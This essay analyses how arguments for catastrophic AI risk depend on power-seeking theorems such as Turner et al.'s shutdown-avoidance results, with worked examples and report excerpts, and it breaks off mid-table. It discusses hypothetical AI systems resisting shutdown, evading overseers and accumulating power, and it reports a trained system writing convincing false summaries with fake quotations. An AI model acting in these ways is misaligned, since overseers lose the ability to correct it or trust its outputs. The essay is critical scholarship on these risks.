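# Testing whether an AI risk argument depends on the theorem it cites

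## What it means for an argument to rest on a theorem

Some of the best-known arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be catastrophic cite a mathematical theorem, such as one about which goals make power useful or what anyone can find out in advance about a computer program. An argument rests on a theorem if removing the theorem would weaken the support for its conclusion or require softer wording. Many cited theorems instead restate in symbols what the writer has already argued in prose, or are never used in the argument at all. The difference matters because readers easily extend the certainty of a proof to related claims that nobody has proved.

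### The argument from power-seeking

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review two influential arguments for catastrophic risk from AI. One is the problem of power-seeking: under certain assumptions, advanced systems are likely to seek power in dangerous ways as they pursue their goals. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sets this argument out in six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. The labels below come from a critic of the argument, Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. By 2070:

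1. (Possibility) It will become possible and financially feasible to build what Carlsmith calls APS systems. They have advanced capabilities, meaning that they beat the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as research or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. And they are strategically aware: their models of the world show, with reasonable accuracy, what gaining or keeping power would bring about.
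2. (Incentives) There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. (Alignment Difficulty) It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet in use, than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. (Power-Seeking) Some deployed systems will meet inputs on which they do seek power in unintended ways, and with high impact. Carlsmith suggests more than a trillion dollars of damage as the mark.
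5. (Disempowerment) Some of this power-seeking will scale until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
6. (Catastrophe) That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith gives each premise a probability, so anyone can calculate how much weakening a premise lowers the probability of the conclusion. None of the premises is mathematical. Any mathematics enters through instrumental convergence, a thesis that supports Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking. It holds that agents with many different final goals would find the same means useful, such as survival, resources and power. According to Thorstad, writers defend Power-Seeking by arguing that power is valuable to agents with many different goals, and they defend Alignment Difficulty by arguing that it is hard to find useful goals for which power would *not*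 be valuable.

Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, during certain storms, sends electricity to only one of them. He calls this misaligned behaviour because it is unintended and results from a problem with the system's objectives, not its competence. It could do a lot of harm, but it does not threaten the entire future. A grid system that hacked into extra computers to serve its favoured town better, or resisted engineers who tried to disconnect it, would be far more worrying. Carlsmith connects the two cases with his version of instrumental convergence. He claims that if a strategically aware planner pursues problematic objectives at all, one should expect by default that on some inputs it will also seek power in ways its designers did not intend. He insists that this is an empirical claim. A grid system that plans cleverly for one town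 without ever considering a plan to seize anything is possible in principle, and training might produce such systems.

The thesis came before the theorems that formalise it. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would improve themselves, guard their goals against modification, protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, found the word too psychological, since most people have good reason to fill out a tax return but nobody has a "drive" to do it. He argued that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chances of realising its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His argument is short and uses no theorem. An agent with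 a goal for the future can often do more to achieve it if it still exists then, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival itself. It is also more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to its goals.

Omohundro and Bostrom both make tendency claims, which are about what happens often or by default, not what must happen. Power-seeking theorems came later. They state that, in a defined model, most goals favour actions that keep more options open. Carlsmith mentions one only in a footnote, as a formal version of a similar argument. What role does the theorem play in Carlsmith's own argument?

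### The parts of a formal citation

An example from politics is easier to analyse than one from AI. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published a result about voting that is now called the jury theorem. It applies when an odd number of people vote on a question with one right answer, each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their errors are independent. Under these conditions, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 64.8 per cent of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98 per cent of the time. A campaigner who wants a town to settle a planning dispute by referendum might cite the theorem and conclude that the town is almost certain to choose the better plan.

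Her citation has four parts. The hypotheses are the conditions under which the theorem holds: there is one right answer, each voter is more likely than not to be right, and voters' errors are independent. The proved conclusion is about any group that meets those conditions. The claim about the real world is that this town will almost certainly choose well. The bridge premise, which connects the proved conclusion to that claim, is that the residents meet the hypotheses, or come close enough for the conclusion to carry over. Condorcet's proof does not establish the bridge premise, so someone has to check it against the town. What they find can reverse the conclusion, because if each resident is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority vote of 101 residents is right about 2 per cent of the time.

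*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) sets out to put "mathematical weight" behind the intuitions of Omohundro and Bostrom. Its hypotheses describe a universe divided into regions. An agent acts in each region, gains or spends resources there, and picks whichever feasible strategy leads to the final state it values most. The agent may be indifferent to a region, perhaps the one where humans live, meaning that its utility (the numerical score it assigns to outcomes) does not depend on what happens there. The paper then proves a lemma about strategies that extract nothing from such a region. If the agent could exploit the region without a net loss of resources, using only what the strategy leaves unspent, then a strategy that includes the exploitation is also feasible and gives the agent at least as much utility. Extra resources never make the agent worse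 off and often help it, so its indifference to humans does little to protect them.

The claim about real AI is that powerful systems will have incentives to reshape the space humans occupy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares openly state their bridge premise, which is that the intuitions are correct "at least insofar as these simple models apply to reality". They also note that the fit is imperfect because real physics is continuous and has no boundaries between regions.

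Other writers leave the bridge premise out. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to re-express their goals as utility functions, and he relies on the expected utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. According to *AI prediction case study 5*, the theorem shows that an agent is open to exploitation unless it is an expected utility maximiser, meaning that it chooses as if it were maximising the probability-weighted average of a score over outcomes. It does not directly follow that an AI system will be driven to become one, because an agent can be exploitable and stay that way. To get from the theorem to his prediction, Omohundro needs a further premise about what pushes real systems to change.

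### What deleting a theorem means

The obvious way to test whether an argument rests on something is to remove it and see whether the argument still works. This needs some care with a theorem, because a theorem is necessarily true and nobody can coherently suppose it false and reason about the result. Asking what would happen if the jury theorem were wrong is like asking what would happen if seven were even. There is no possible situation in which either supposition holds.

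In this test, the theorem stays true, but the writer may no longer use it to draw any conclusion about the system in question, whether a town or an AI model. This in effect suspends the bridge premise, which is milder than denying it. Someone who denies the premise after discovering that the residents all get their facts from one unreliable newspaper also has a reason to expect a bad result. Suspending the premise adds no information about the town and only means asking what other support the campaigner has.

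### Linked and convergent support

Informal logic, the study of arguments in ordinary language, distinguishes two ways premises can support a conclusion. Premises give linked support when they support the conclusion only together, and convergent support when each gives it some support alone. *The Linked-Convergent Distinction* (Hitchcock, 2014) offers a clear example of each. The linked example is an argument that there is no life on Mars because its atmosphere is in a stable equilibrium, and it would not be if there were life there. Neither premise supports the conclusion without the other. The convergent example is an argument against capital punishment, which might have as its premises that nobody can reverse an execution and that long prison terms deter crime just as well. A reader who rejects the premise about deterrence can still accept the one about irreversibility.

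*Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures* (Yu and Zenker, 2022) describes five tests for telling linked arguments from convergent ones, which the logician Douglas Walton listed in a 1996 survey. In four of them, one either supposes a premise false or suspends it, treating it as neither known to be true nor known to be false, and then checks either whether the conclusion has no support at all or whether it has too little. The fifth test is whether the premises support the conclusion much more strongly together than separately. The tests that suppose a premise false are unavailable for a theorem, which leaves suspension.

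A theorem and its bridge premise are linked. The jury theorem alone implies nothing about the town, and the fact that residents make up their minds independently does not by itself establish that their majority is reliable. This leaves open how the pair relates to the other reasons for the conclusion. If the pair is linked to those reasons too, the whole argument may fail without it, but if it converges with them, they may be enough to support the conclusion.

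Applying the suspension test takes judgment. Yu and Zenker discuss an observer who infers that a man has been swimming because his swimsuit is wet and his hair is plastered down. Most people would call these two separate signs. But suspending either one removes some support for the conclusion, and on Stephen Thomas's version of the test, any such loss makes the premises linked. *The Argument Scheme-based Approach to Argument Structure* (Yu 2025) gives an example where the test fails for a different reason. Someone says that an air conditioner is better than a fan because it is cheaper and easier to install. The reasons are plainly separate, but both are false, so suspending one leaves no support and the test classifies them as linked. Yu and Zenker's general complaint is that an analyst has to judge how strong an argument is before classifying its structure, although the classification was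 supposed to come first.

Hitchcock advises evaluating an argument without worrying about whether it is linked or convergent. That seems right for anyone checking a citation, since the purpose is to evaluate the support. His caution about refutation also applies to theorems. Walton valued the distinction because it determines how a critic can refute an argument. CNRS's *Linked Argumentation* explains that a critic can refute a linked argument by refuting one premise, but has to test convergent arguments one by one. Hitchcock replies that even a linked argument may survive a false premise. If the false premise "Mars is an asteroid" is added to the argument about life on Mars, the argument is exactly as good as before.

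He also cautions that doubting a premise is different from leaving it out. Suppose someone argues from two premises that doctors should not deceive patients about their condition: public knowledge that doctors are allowed to do so would have worse consequences than public knowledge that they are not, and deception is unjustified under such conditions. A reader who doubts the second premise, a general rule about deception, will find the argument weak, but might find moderate support in a version that omits the rule and relies on the consequences alone. A fair test of whether an argument depends on a theorem therefore requires rewriting the argument as strongly as possible without the theorem, rather than just deleting the theorem and looking at what is left.

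### Needed, replaceable or idle

We can test whether an argument rests on a theorem by supposing that the theorem doesn't apply and checking whether the conclusion still holds. The theorem is needed if the conclusion then fails or has to be weakened. It is replaceable if the conclusion still holds because of other support we can name. It is idle if the argument never used it to reach the conclusion.

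Any of the three can apply to the campaigner's theorem, depending on what she concludes. If she says that the town is *almost certain* to choose the better plan, she needs the jury theorem or something like it, because ordinary confidence in one's neighbours does not justify near-certainty. If she says only that the town is likely to choose better than the mayor would, and past referendums have turned out better than past mayors' decisions, that record can replace the theorem. If she concludes that residents should decide because they will have to live with the result, the theorem plays no part in her argument.

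"Must become weaker" refers to the wording of the conclusion, not to the reader's confidence in it. Otherwise, any theorem that added any confidence would count as needed, which is the same problem as in the wet swimsuit example. How much confidence a replaceable theorem adds is disputed. Hitchcock reports a formula of Selinger's on which two independent arguments, each making a claim acceptable to degree 3/4, together make it acceptable to degree 7/8. Pollock doubted that independent reasons add up at all, and would leave the claim at 3/4. Removing one of the two arguments therefore lowers the claim's acceptability by 1/8 or not at all, and the claim keeps most of its support on either view.

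Whether an argument needs the theorem it cites is a separate question from whether it applies the theorem soundly, and every combination of answers occurs. Each case in the table cites the jury theorem.

| | Application sound | Application unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Needed | A laboratory runs 101 independent tests, each right 60 per cent of the time, and reports that the majority result is right about 98 per cent of the time. | The campaigner says that the town is almost certain to choose the better plan. Most residents rely on the same newspaper. |
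| Replaceable or idle | A hospital has three radiologists read each scan separately. Its own records already show that such panels make fewer mistakes. | The campaigner says that residents should decide because they will live with the result. Most residents rely on the same newspaper. |

The newspaper defeats her claim of near-certainty but doesn't affect her claim about who should decide. A critic who raises it against the second claim has only corrected a citation. Defenders can make a similar mistake. The hospital's statistician might prove that the radiologists meet the theorem's hypotheses while adding little to the case for panels, because the records had already made that case.

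### Which conclusion?

Whether an argument rests on a theorem depends on the argument's exact conclusion, so a phrase like "instrumental convergence" is too loose to test. Thorstad finds two claims in Bostrom's statement of it. Goal Realization holds that certain things would increase an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit holds that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Bostrom treats the second claim as following from the first, but Thorstad objects that agents have many goals and will not always sacrifice the rest for one. He writes that money would help him with much of what he wants, but he still would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it.

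Carlsmith had already considered this kind of human restraint, and he attributes some of it to circumstances. Most people do not devote themselves to founding a billion-dollar company, because the returns to the effort are too low, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. That is a fair reply about Goal Pursuit, but Thorstad argues that the six premises need an even stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power *to a degree* that would, if they succeeded, permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

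A theorem cited for Goal Realization is replaceable at best, because anyone can see without it that money and computing power help with most projects. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that their own theorems will look trivial to readers who already find Omohundro's reasoning obvious. Such everyday reasoning does not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. An argument that uses a theorem to establish it therefore depends on the theorem being strong enough to do so, which Thorstad denies. Two readers could agree on every fact about a power-seeking theorem and still disagree about whether "the AI risk argument" needs it, because one has Goal Realization in mind and the other Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

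## Writing out the argument and the theorem it cites

A published argument rarely contains the theorem it relies on. It usually has one clause with a reference attached, and the theorem itself is in another paper, behind several pages of definitions. Before testing whether the argument needs the theorem, a reader has to write both of them out:

1. Find the sentence that cites the theorem, and look up which work its reference points to.
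2. Write down the claim that the sentence supports, and supply the quantifier ("all", "most", "some") if the writer left it out.
3. Open the cited paper and copy out the theorem's hypotheses, quantifiers and conclusion. Include the definition of any term that also has an everyday meaning.
4. Write the bridge premise that would connect the theorem's conclusion to the claim. The writer may never have stated it.
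5. Mark whatever the theorem's authors offer as a conjecture or an expectation.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* is a good paper to practise on. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) presented it in 2021 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. According to Thorstad, most later power-seeking theorems build on the paper's model.

### The citing sentence and its claim

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) is a guide for researchers on analysing existential risks from AI. An appendix covers eight speculative hazards, the last being power-seeking. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that agents with more power are better able to accomplish their goals. Their next sentence begins, "Therefore, it has been shown that agents have incentives to acquire and maintain power", and cites only the paper by Turner and colleagues.

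The sentence appeals to both an everyday argument in the sentence before ("therefore") and a proof ("shown"). The guide makes the same point in two other places, with different support each time. In the main text, Hendrycks and Mazeika cite Turner and colleagues only for the claim that power helps agents pursue their goals more effectively. They then derive an incentive to acquire power by adding that people have strong reasons to build agents that can accomplish many goals. In a later appendix, on making models averse to power, they assert the incentive without a citation.

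The quantifier is also missing, so "agents" could mean all, most or typical agents. The fairest reading, and the one to compare with the theorem, is that most capable AI agents, whatever their goals, will have an incentive to gain and keep power.

### The model

Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes, or MDPs, a standard model of an agent that makes one decision after another. An MDP has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and the chosen action. The agent always knows which state it is in. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's plain-language account of the work, uses the video game Pac-Man as an example. The state is everything on the screen, and how the player got there doesn't affect what can happen next.

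A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on total reward. The agent discounts later rewards before adding them up, multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γ^*t*, where γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 1/2, a reward on the next turn counts for half as much as one now, and a reward two turns away counts for a quarter. The agent chooses the best next state when γ is close to 0, while almost all the value comes from where it ends up when γ is close to 1. At γ = 1 the paper considers agents that maximise their average reward per step over an unlimited future, so rewards collected along the way don't matter.

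"Power" is the term that most needs its definition copied out. The paper prints it in capitals, and it means something like the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions *R*, of [*V\**(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V\** is the discounted reward that an optimal policy for *R* collects from state *s* onwards. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for starting in *s*, which the agent cannot affect. The factor in front stops the quantity from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. A state with no way out then has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. If the agent can move directly from a state to either of two permanent end states, that state has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With three end states to choose from, it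 is 3/4.

A state has high POWER if an agent could do well from there under many reward functions, including harmless ones. The definition doesn't mention people, money or weapons. POWER-seeking is relative, in that one action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much. Turner gives the example of a clown who steals millions of dollars from organised crime and then burns the money. Stealing the money was POWER-seeking, but burning it gave that POWER up, so there is no single answer to whether the clown was seeking power.

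### Counting goals in a small case

The paper's title describes what optimal policies "tend" to do, and the theorems state this as a claim about "most" reward functions. There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" needs a definition.

An agent has two actions. One shuts it down permanently. The other takes it to a waiting state, from which it can go to either of two end states, A and B, and stay there. It maximises average reward, so only the end state matters. Assign the rewards 3, 2 and 1 to the three end states in every possible order:

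| Shutdown | A | B | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Go on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Go on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Go on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Go on |

Shutting down is best in two of the six cases and going on is best in four. Turner and colleagues generalise this count. They take a reward function, shuffle which state gets which reward in every possible way, and compare how many of the shuffled versions favour each option. A statement holds for "most" reward functions if, for every starting reward function, at least as many shuffled versions favour it as oppose it. They also define "most" for probability distributions over reward functions, which covers cases where nobody is sure what the agent's goal will be.

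This is weaker than "most" in ordinary English, because "at least as many" allows a tie. Under a further condition the favoured option has a strict majority, but only for some starting reward functions, and the theorems don't give the size of that majority. In the discussion section, Turner and colleagues ask whether an environment with a million suitable symmetries would produce a stronger tendency than an environment with one, and leave the question open.

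The method of proof explains why a tie is the worst possible result. Swapping the rewards of Shutdown and A pairs each row of the table where shutting down is best with a different row where going on is best. The first row becomes the third, and the second becomes the fourth. The swap also turns the last two rows into each other, and going on is best in both, which produces the majority. The general proofs use the same idea on larger environments.

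Turning the count into a probability takes another assumption. Suppose there are *k* end states besides shutdown, and all *k* + 1 rewards are independent and identically distributed (IID) draws from a continuous distribution. Each end state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best with probability 1/(*k* + 1). That is a third when there are two other end states, as in the table, and one in a hundred when there are 99. These figures depend on the IID assumption, and Turner's account says outright that nobody should expect IID rewards in realistic tasks. It adds that without the assumption, someone could make up a case in which only one state ever has any reward, so going there would be best.

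The account describes version 6 of the paper, whose theorems generally assumed IID rewards. Turner added a note in July 2021 saying that the theorems no longer need this assumption. The later version relies instead on a count over shuffled rewards. A reader carrying out the third step should check which version a writer cited, because theorems with different hypotheses appear under the same title.

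### The theorems

The two main theorems are about options. An "option" in the paper is a whole future, described by how often the agent will visit each state if it follows a particular policy, with later visits discounted. One set of options contains a copy of another if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every option in the second set into an option in the first.

The first theorem is about states. If the options at one state contain a copy of those at another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most distributions over reward functions, at any discount rate. (The copy can leave out futures that no reward function would ever make the single best choice, such as switching back and forth forever between two states when the agent could stay in the better one.)

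The second theorem compares two actions, A and B. Suppose the futures that begin with A contain a copy of the futures that begin with B, and the agent can reach either group of states only by taking the matching action now. Then A is at least as likely to be optimal as B for most distributions over reward functions, again at any discount rate. If the agent also can never return to its starting state after taking B, then A tends to seek more POWER as well. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot in a room with a vase. Breaking the vase immediately would strictly reduce the robot's options, so optimal policies tend not to do it.

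An action can lead to more POWER than an alternative and still be optimal for only a minority of reward functions. An appendix to the paper gives an example in a small environment with random rewards, where going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3. Going north is optimal for only a third of reward functions, since for the rest it is a detour. This counterexample rules out the claim that actions tend to be optimal *because* they lead to more POWER. The environment must meet particular conditions for the actions that seek POWER to be the same ones that are optimal for most reward functions.

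Avoiding shutdown is a separate result, with different hypotheses. It follows from a theorem that Turner and colleagues call their main result, which is about agents that maximise average reward. Suppose there are at least two states in which such an agent could stay forever, and choose any one of them. For most reward functions, ending up somewhere else is at least as likely to be optimal as staying in the chosen state. If that state is an ordinary one, such as the middle of a room, a robot may still pass through it and only tends not to stay there forever. But an agent that enters shutdown can never leave, so if it tends not to end up there, it must tend not to go there at all. In Pac-Man, dying leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes within reach. Optimal players therefore tend not to die at once, even though most reward functions don't resemble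 the game's actual score.

The restriction to average reward is easy to overlook, but it changes the result in the example with the rewards 3, 2 and 1. Suppose that the waiting state has a reward of 0 and γ is 1/2. An agent that goes on starts collecting its final reward one step later than an agent that shuts down, which halves that reward's value. An end state with reward 3 then counts as 1.5, so a shutdown state with reward 2 is better. Shutting down becomes best in four of the six cases instead of two. The theorem about actions holds at every discount rate, but it doesn't apply here because no future that passes through the waiting state is a copy of going straight to one state and remaining there. It would apply if the agent could also remain in the waiting state, though its count would then shuffle that state's reward along with the others. Turner and colleagues extend the POWER half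 of their result to discount rates close to 1 and leave the half about what is optimal to future work.

Anyone who copies the hypotheses from a summary can miss this restriction. Thorstad restates the theorems in a simpler form and uses the theorem about actions to derive the shutdown result for any discount rate. But in his example environment, which comes from the paper, the agent cannot remain at the entrance to the left-hand room, so the theorem does not cover the choice between going left and shutting down. His objections to the argument from power-seeking don't depend on this step.

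### What the paper leaves unproved

The theorems apply to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, not to trained systems. Turner and colleagues point out that most real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They expect the key conclusions to generalise, but state that their results do not mathematically *prove* (their italics) that superintelligent AI agents will seek power.

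The theorems also don't establish how likely any particular goal is. The count weights every shuffled reward function equally, though Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some of them than others. In the discussion, they write that without other information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking under the theorems' conditions, but that there is other information, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They answer that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't reward bad kinds of power-seeking. That may well be true, but it is a claim about design that the theorems don't support.

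Turner and colleagues raise the worry about harm to humans in their introduction, but none of their theorems covers it. In the discussion, they imagine an intelligent agent that begins to misbehave while its designers can still deactivate it. They write, "Average-optimal agents would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible." Then, "extrapolating from our results", they conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". Two paragraphs later they add that they have no formal account yet of whether or when seeking POWER leads an agent to disempower others. They don't call the claim about deactivation an extrapolation, but it also goes further than the theorem. The theorem concerns an agent that chooses whether to enter a shutdown state, and a designer with a switch may not give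 the agent that choice.

Written out in full, the argument behind the sentence in Hendrycks and Mazeika looks something like this:

1. (Proved) In a finite, fully observable MDP with an inescapable shutdown state and other states where the agent could stay forever, policies that maximise average reward tend to avoid shutdown, where "tend" refers to a count over shuffled reward functions.
2. (Bridge premise, about the environment) The situation of a real AI system is enough like such an MDP, with shutdown as one outcome among many.
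3. (Bridge premise, about the agent) The system chooses enough like an optimal policy for some reward function, and cares enough about the long run.
4. (Bridge premise, about goals) The process that gives the system its goals does not specially favour the ones for which shutdown is best.
5. (Follows from 1 to 4) Most such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut down.
6. (Conjectured) They will also tend to accumulate resources, at the expense of others.
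7. (The claim) Most capable AI agents will have an incentive to gain and keep power.

The proof covers only the first line. It supports claims about *keeping* power more than claims about gaining it, since staying in operation is one way of keeping power. The theorems about options do cover gaining POWER in the technical sense, but the guide's next sentence uses the word in its ordinary sense when it warns that AIs with substantial power could become especially dangerous if they are not aligned with human values. To get from the technical sense to the ordinary one, the argument needs the sixth line or something like it. Hendrycks and Mazeika might reply that they never meant the theorem to support all this, and that the everyday argument before it was enough. If so, "it has been shown" is the wrong phrase, because it implies that the matter is settled.

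### How other writers cite the paper

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) describe the same paper more cautiously in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, saying that existing results demonstrate power-seeking incentives "for most reward functions". This wording keeps the quantifier, although "most" still needs its technical definition. They treat the effect of training as a separate problem and investigate it under simplifying assumptions of their own. Their abstract alone makes clear that the earlier theorems had not settled what trained agents do.

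Turner has relied more heavily on the paper in conversation. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he said that his case against building AI around maximising an objective "leans on" the paper, and that he thought only "a very small set of objective functions" would avoid catastrophe. The theorems guarantee only that the favoured option gets at least half of the votes. Showing that the set is "very small" requires something like the 1/(*k* + 1) calculation with a large *k*, and hence IID rewards or another assumption about which goals are likely. Showing that the remaining objectives lead to catastrophe also requires the conjecture. He presented the claim as his opinion, saying "I think", so a writer who repeats it should cite the interview and not the theorem.

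Thorstad's 2026 article cites one paper, by Turner and colleagues, in three different ways. In his introduction, he lists them among the scholars who defend concerns about existential risk. A little later he names them as a source for the argument that agents with a wide variety of goals "will be motivated to seek power", and so disempower humanity. Both sentences fairly describe what worries the researchers, but a reader who took them as reports of the theorems would misunderstand what the paper proves. When he turns to the mathematics, he says they aim, more modestly, to show that for most reward functions, "in some sense", an agent gains power by keeping its options open, so many artificial agents may try to do so. He also remarks that they take the step to resource accumulation without extended argument. His description of the mathematics is the one to use when checking what the theorem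 contributes.

### Turner's later reservations

Turner has since become one of the sharper critics of using this work to predict what AI systems will do. In May 2023 he added a note to the top of his plain-language account, calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He wrote that it gives a "cripplingly unrealistic" picture of the role of reward functions in reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding some of its behaviour), and that he expected it to harm readers' intuitions about alignment. He advised them to first absorb his later essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*.

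The essay's title states the objection. In an MDP, the reward function serves as the agent's goal, because an optimal policy is by definition one that maximises it. In actual training, developers use reward to adjust a system, strengthening whatever produced the rewarded behaviour. The resulting system may have learned to pursue something else, or may not pursue any single goal. Counting reward functions is therefore different from counting the goals that trained systems might have. Turner and colleagues also revised the paper after the conference accepted it, to point out that optimal policies can be "qualitatively divorced" from the policies that real systems learn.

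Turner still calls the technical claims correct, so a critic who quotes the 2023 note as a refutation of the mathematics has misread it. He no longer accepts the bridge premise about the agent, the third line of the argument above. His follow-up work moved away from optimal policies and treated reward functions more realistically. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote before he added the note, so they could not have taken it into account. A writer who cites the original paper today for a claim about trained systems needs to defend the bridge premise with other evidence.

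## Deleting the theorem and rebuilding the argument

With the argument and the theorem both written out, a reader can take the theorem away and see what the argument still supports. The check has four steps:

1. Strike out the citation and every sentence that borrows the theorem's conclusion.
2. Write the strongest argument that remains. It may use any evidence the writer had at the time, but not the theorem or any claim that comes from it.
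3. Compare the new conclusion with the old one word by word. The words to watch are quantifiers ("most", "many"), verbs that express likelihood ("will", "may") and the subject of the claim.
4. Record the loss: which words had to change, whether the theorem was needed, replaceable or idle, and how much confidence went with it.

Deleting the theorem takes more care than it seems to, because arguments often repeat a theorem's claim without citing it again, as Hendrycks and Mazeika's guide does with the incentive to acquire power. If someone deletes only the sentence with the citation, the claim remains elsewhere, and the argument seems not to need the theorem.

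### A passage from the International AI Safety Report

At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and 30 countries and several international bodies nominated an advisory panel. The first full version, the *International AI Safety Report*, appeared in January 2025 with contributions from 96 experts. One section covers loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems begin operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

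Part of that section describes how training can go wrong. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a game-playing system for picking up a coin that at first appeared in one place. When the coin appeared somewhere else, the system ignored it and went to the old location. In another, people with limited time rated a system's summaries. The system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but increasingly false, some with fake quotations that the raters took for real. Both experiments suggest that a system can learn to pursue something nobody intended, but they don't show that it would resist correction, and the mistake in the game was harmless.

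The link between wrong goals and resistance comes mainly from a passage on mathematics. The writers report that, in some models, most ways for a capable, goal-directed system to generalise from its training would lead it to undermine control or seek power. They cite Krakovna and Kramar for this, along with four papers with closely related results, including the one by Turner and colleagues. They explain informally that most goals are harder to achieve reliably under an overseer, who might interfere, so the system has an incentive to evade the overseer's control. For example, a system whose only goal is to fetch coffee cannot do so if someone switches it off. They conclude that if training gives a sufficiently capable system the wrong goals, "these goals will disproportionately lead to control-undermining behaviour".

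The five citations go first, along with the sentence about most ways of generalising. The conclusion goes too, because the writers attribute it to the mathematical models. The informal explanation can stay, since anyone can follow it without a model, but it has to lose the word "most". The coffee example shows that one goal gives a system a reason to avoid shutdown, and says nothing about how many others do. The rebuilt argument then runs as follows:

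1. Training sometimes gives a system a goal that nobody intended, as the coin and the summaries suggest.
2. An overseer who notices a system pursuing such a goal will usually try to stop or correct it.
3. Oversight therefore makes the system less likely to achieve the goal.
4. A system that can plan and understands its own situation can work this out, and then has a reason to evade oversight.
5. Some systems with that reason and the necessary abilities will probably act on it.
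6. So capable systems with the wrong goals may well undermine human control.

The rebuilt version has "may well" where the original had "will". Whether it can keep "disproportionately" depends on what the word meant. If the word compared wrong goals with right ones, the second premise supports it, because an overseer has less reason to interfere with a system that is doing what people want. On this reading, the argument can keep the word even if the theorems are replaced.

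But the word could also mean that a large majority of the wrong goals a system might acquire would lead it to undermine control. The sentence about "most possible ways to generalise" suggests that this is the intended meaning, and nothing in the rebuilt argument supports that claim. More examples like the coffee would not help much, because someone could reply with as many wrong goals that would not lead a system to undermine control. For instance, a system that had learned to finish every task as early as possible, however badly, might not resist being switched off. Showing which kind of goal is more common requires a count of goals, so this claim depends on the theorems, which offer the only one.

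They don't support it well, though, and the writers practically say so in the next paragraph, where they warn that the findings do not directly imply that such behaviour is likely in practice. They add that some key models "wrongly assume" that every way of generalising is equally likely, and that nobody can directly observe the "goals" of a general-purpose AI model or understands the concept well. So the strongest word in the passage depends on a count that uses an assumption the writers call wrong.

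The section also has a broader conclusion, that experts disagree about loss of control. Some consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest chance that deserves attention because the outcome could be so severe. This conclusion doesn't depend on the theorems, since it only summarizes expert opinion.

### Three editions of the same report

The January 2025 report has a predecessor and a successor, and the successor does not include the mathematics, so someone else appears to have already done a deletion check.

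The predecessor, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (interim version, May 2024), cites "mathematical findings" from seven papers, four of which reappear in the January 2025 list. According to these findings, in models of idealised, goal-directed agents, many agents that plan well enough would hinder human attempts to interfere with their goals, and many could also tend to accumulate resources and avoid deactivation. The report warns that most of this research assumes a randomly chosen goal, although developers can do a lot to influence which goals a system ends up with. It also cites J. D. Gallow's philosophical paper *Instrumental Divergence* for the view that a random goal does not imply all of these behaviours.

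The next edition came out in February 2026. Its section on loss of control has no passage about mathematical models. The section adds 64 works to the reference list, none of them among the five papers from January 2025. A few of the 64 have formal content, such as one on corrigibility (an AI system's openness to correction) in games with several agents, but the section cites these for possible remedies, not to show that AI systems would resist control.

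| Edition | Papers cited for the mathematics | Claim about AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Seven | In idealised models, many capable agents would hinder interference with their goals. |
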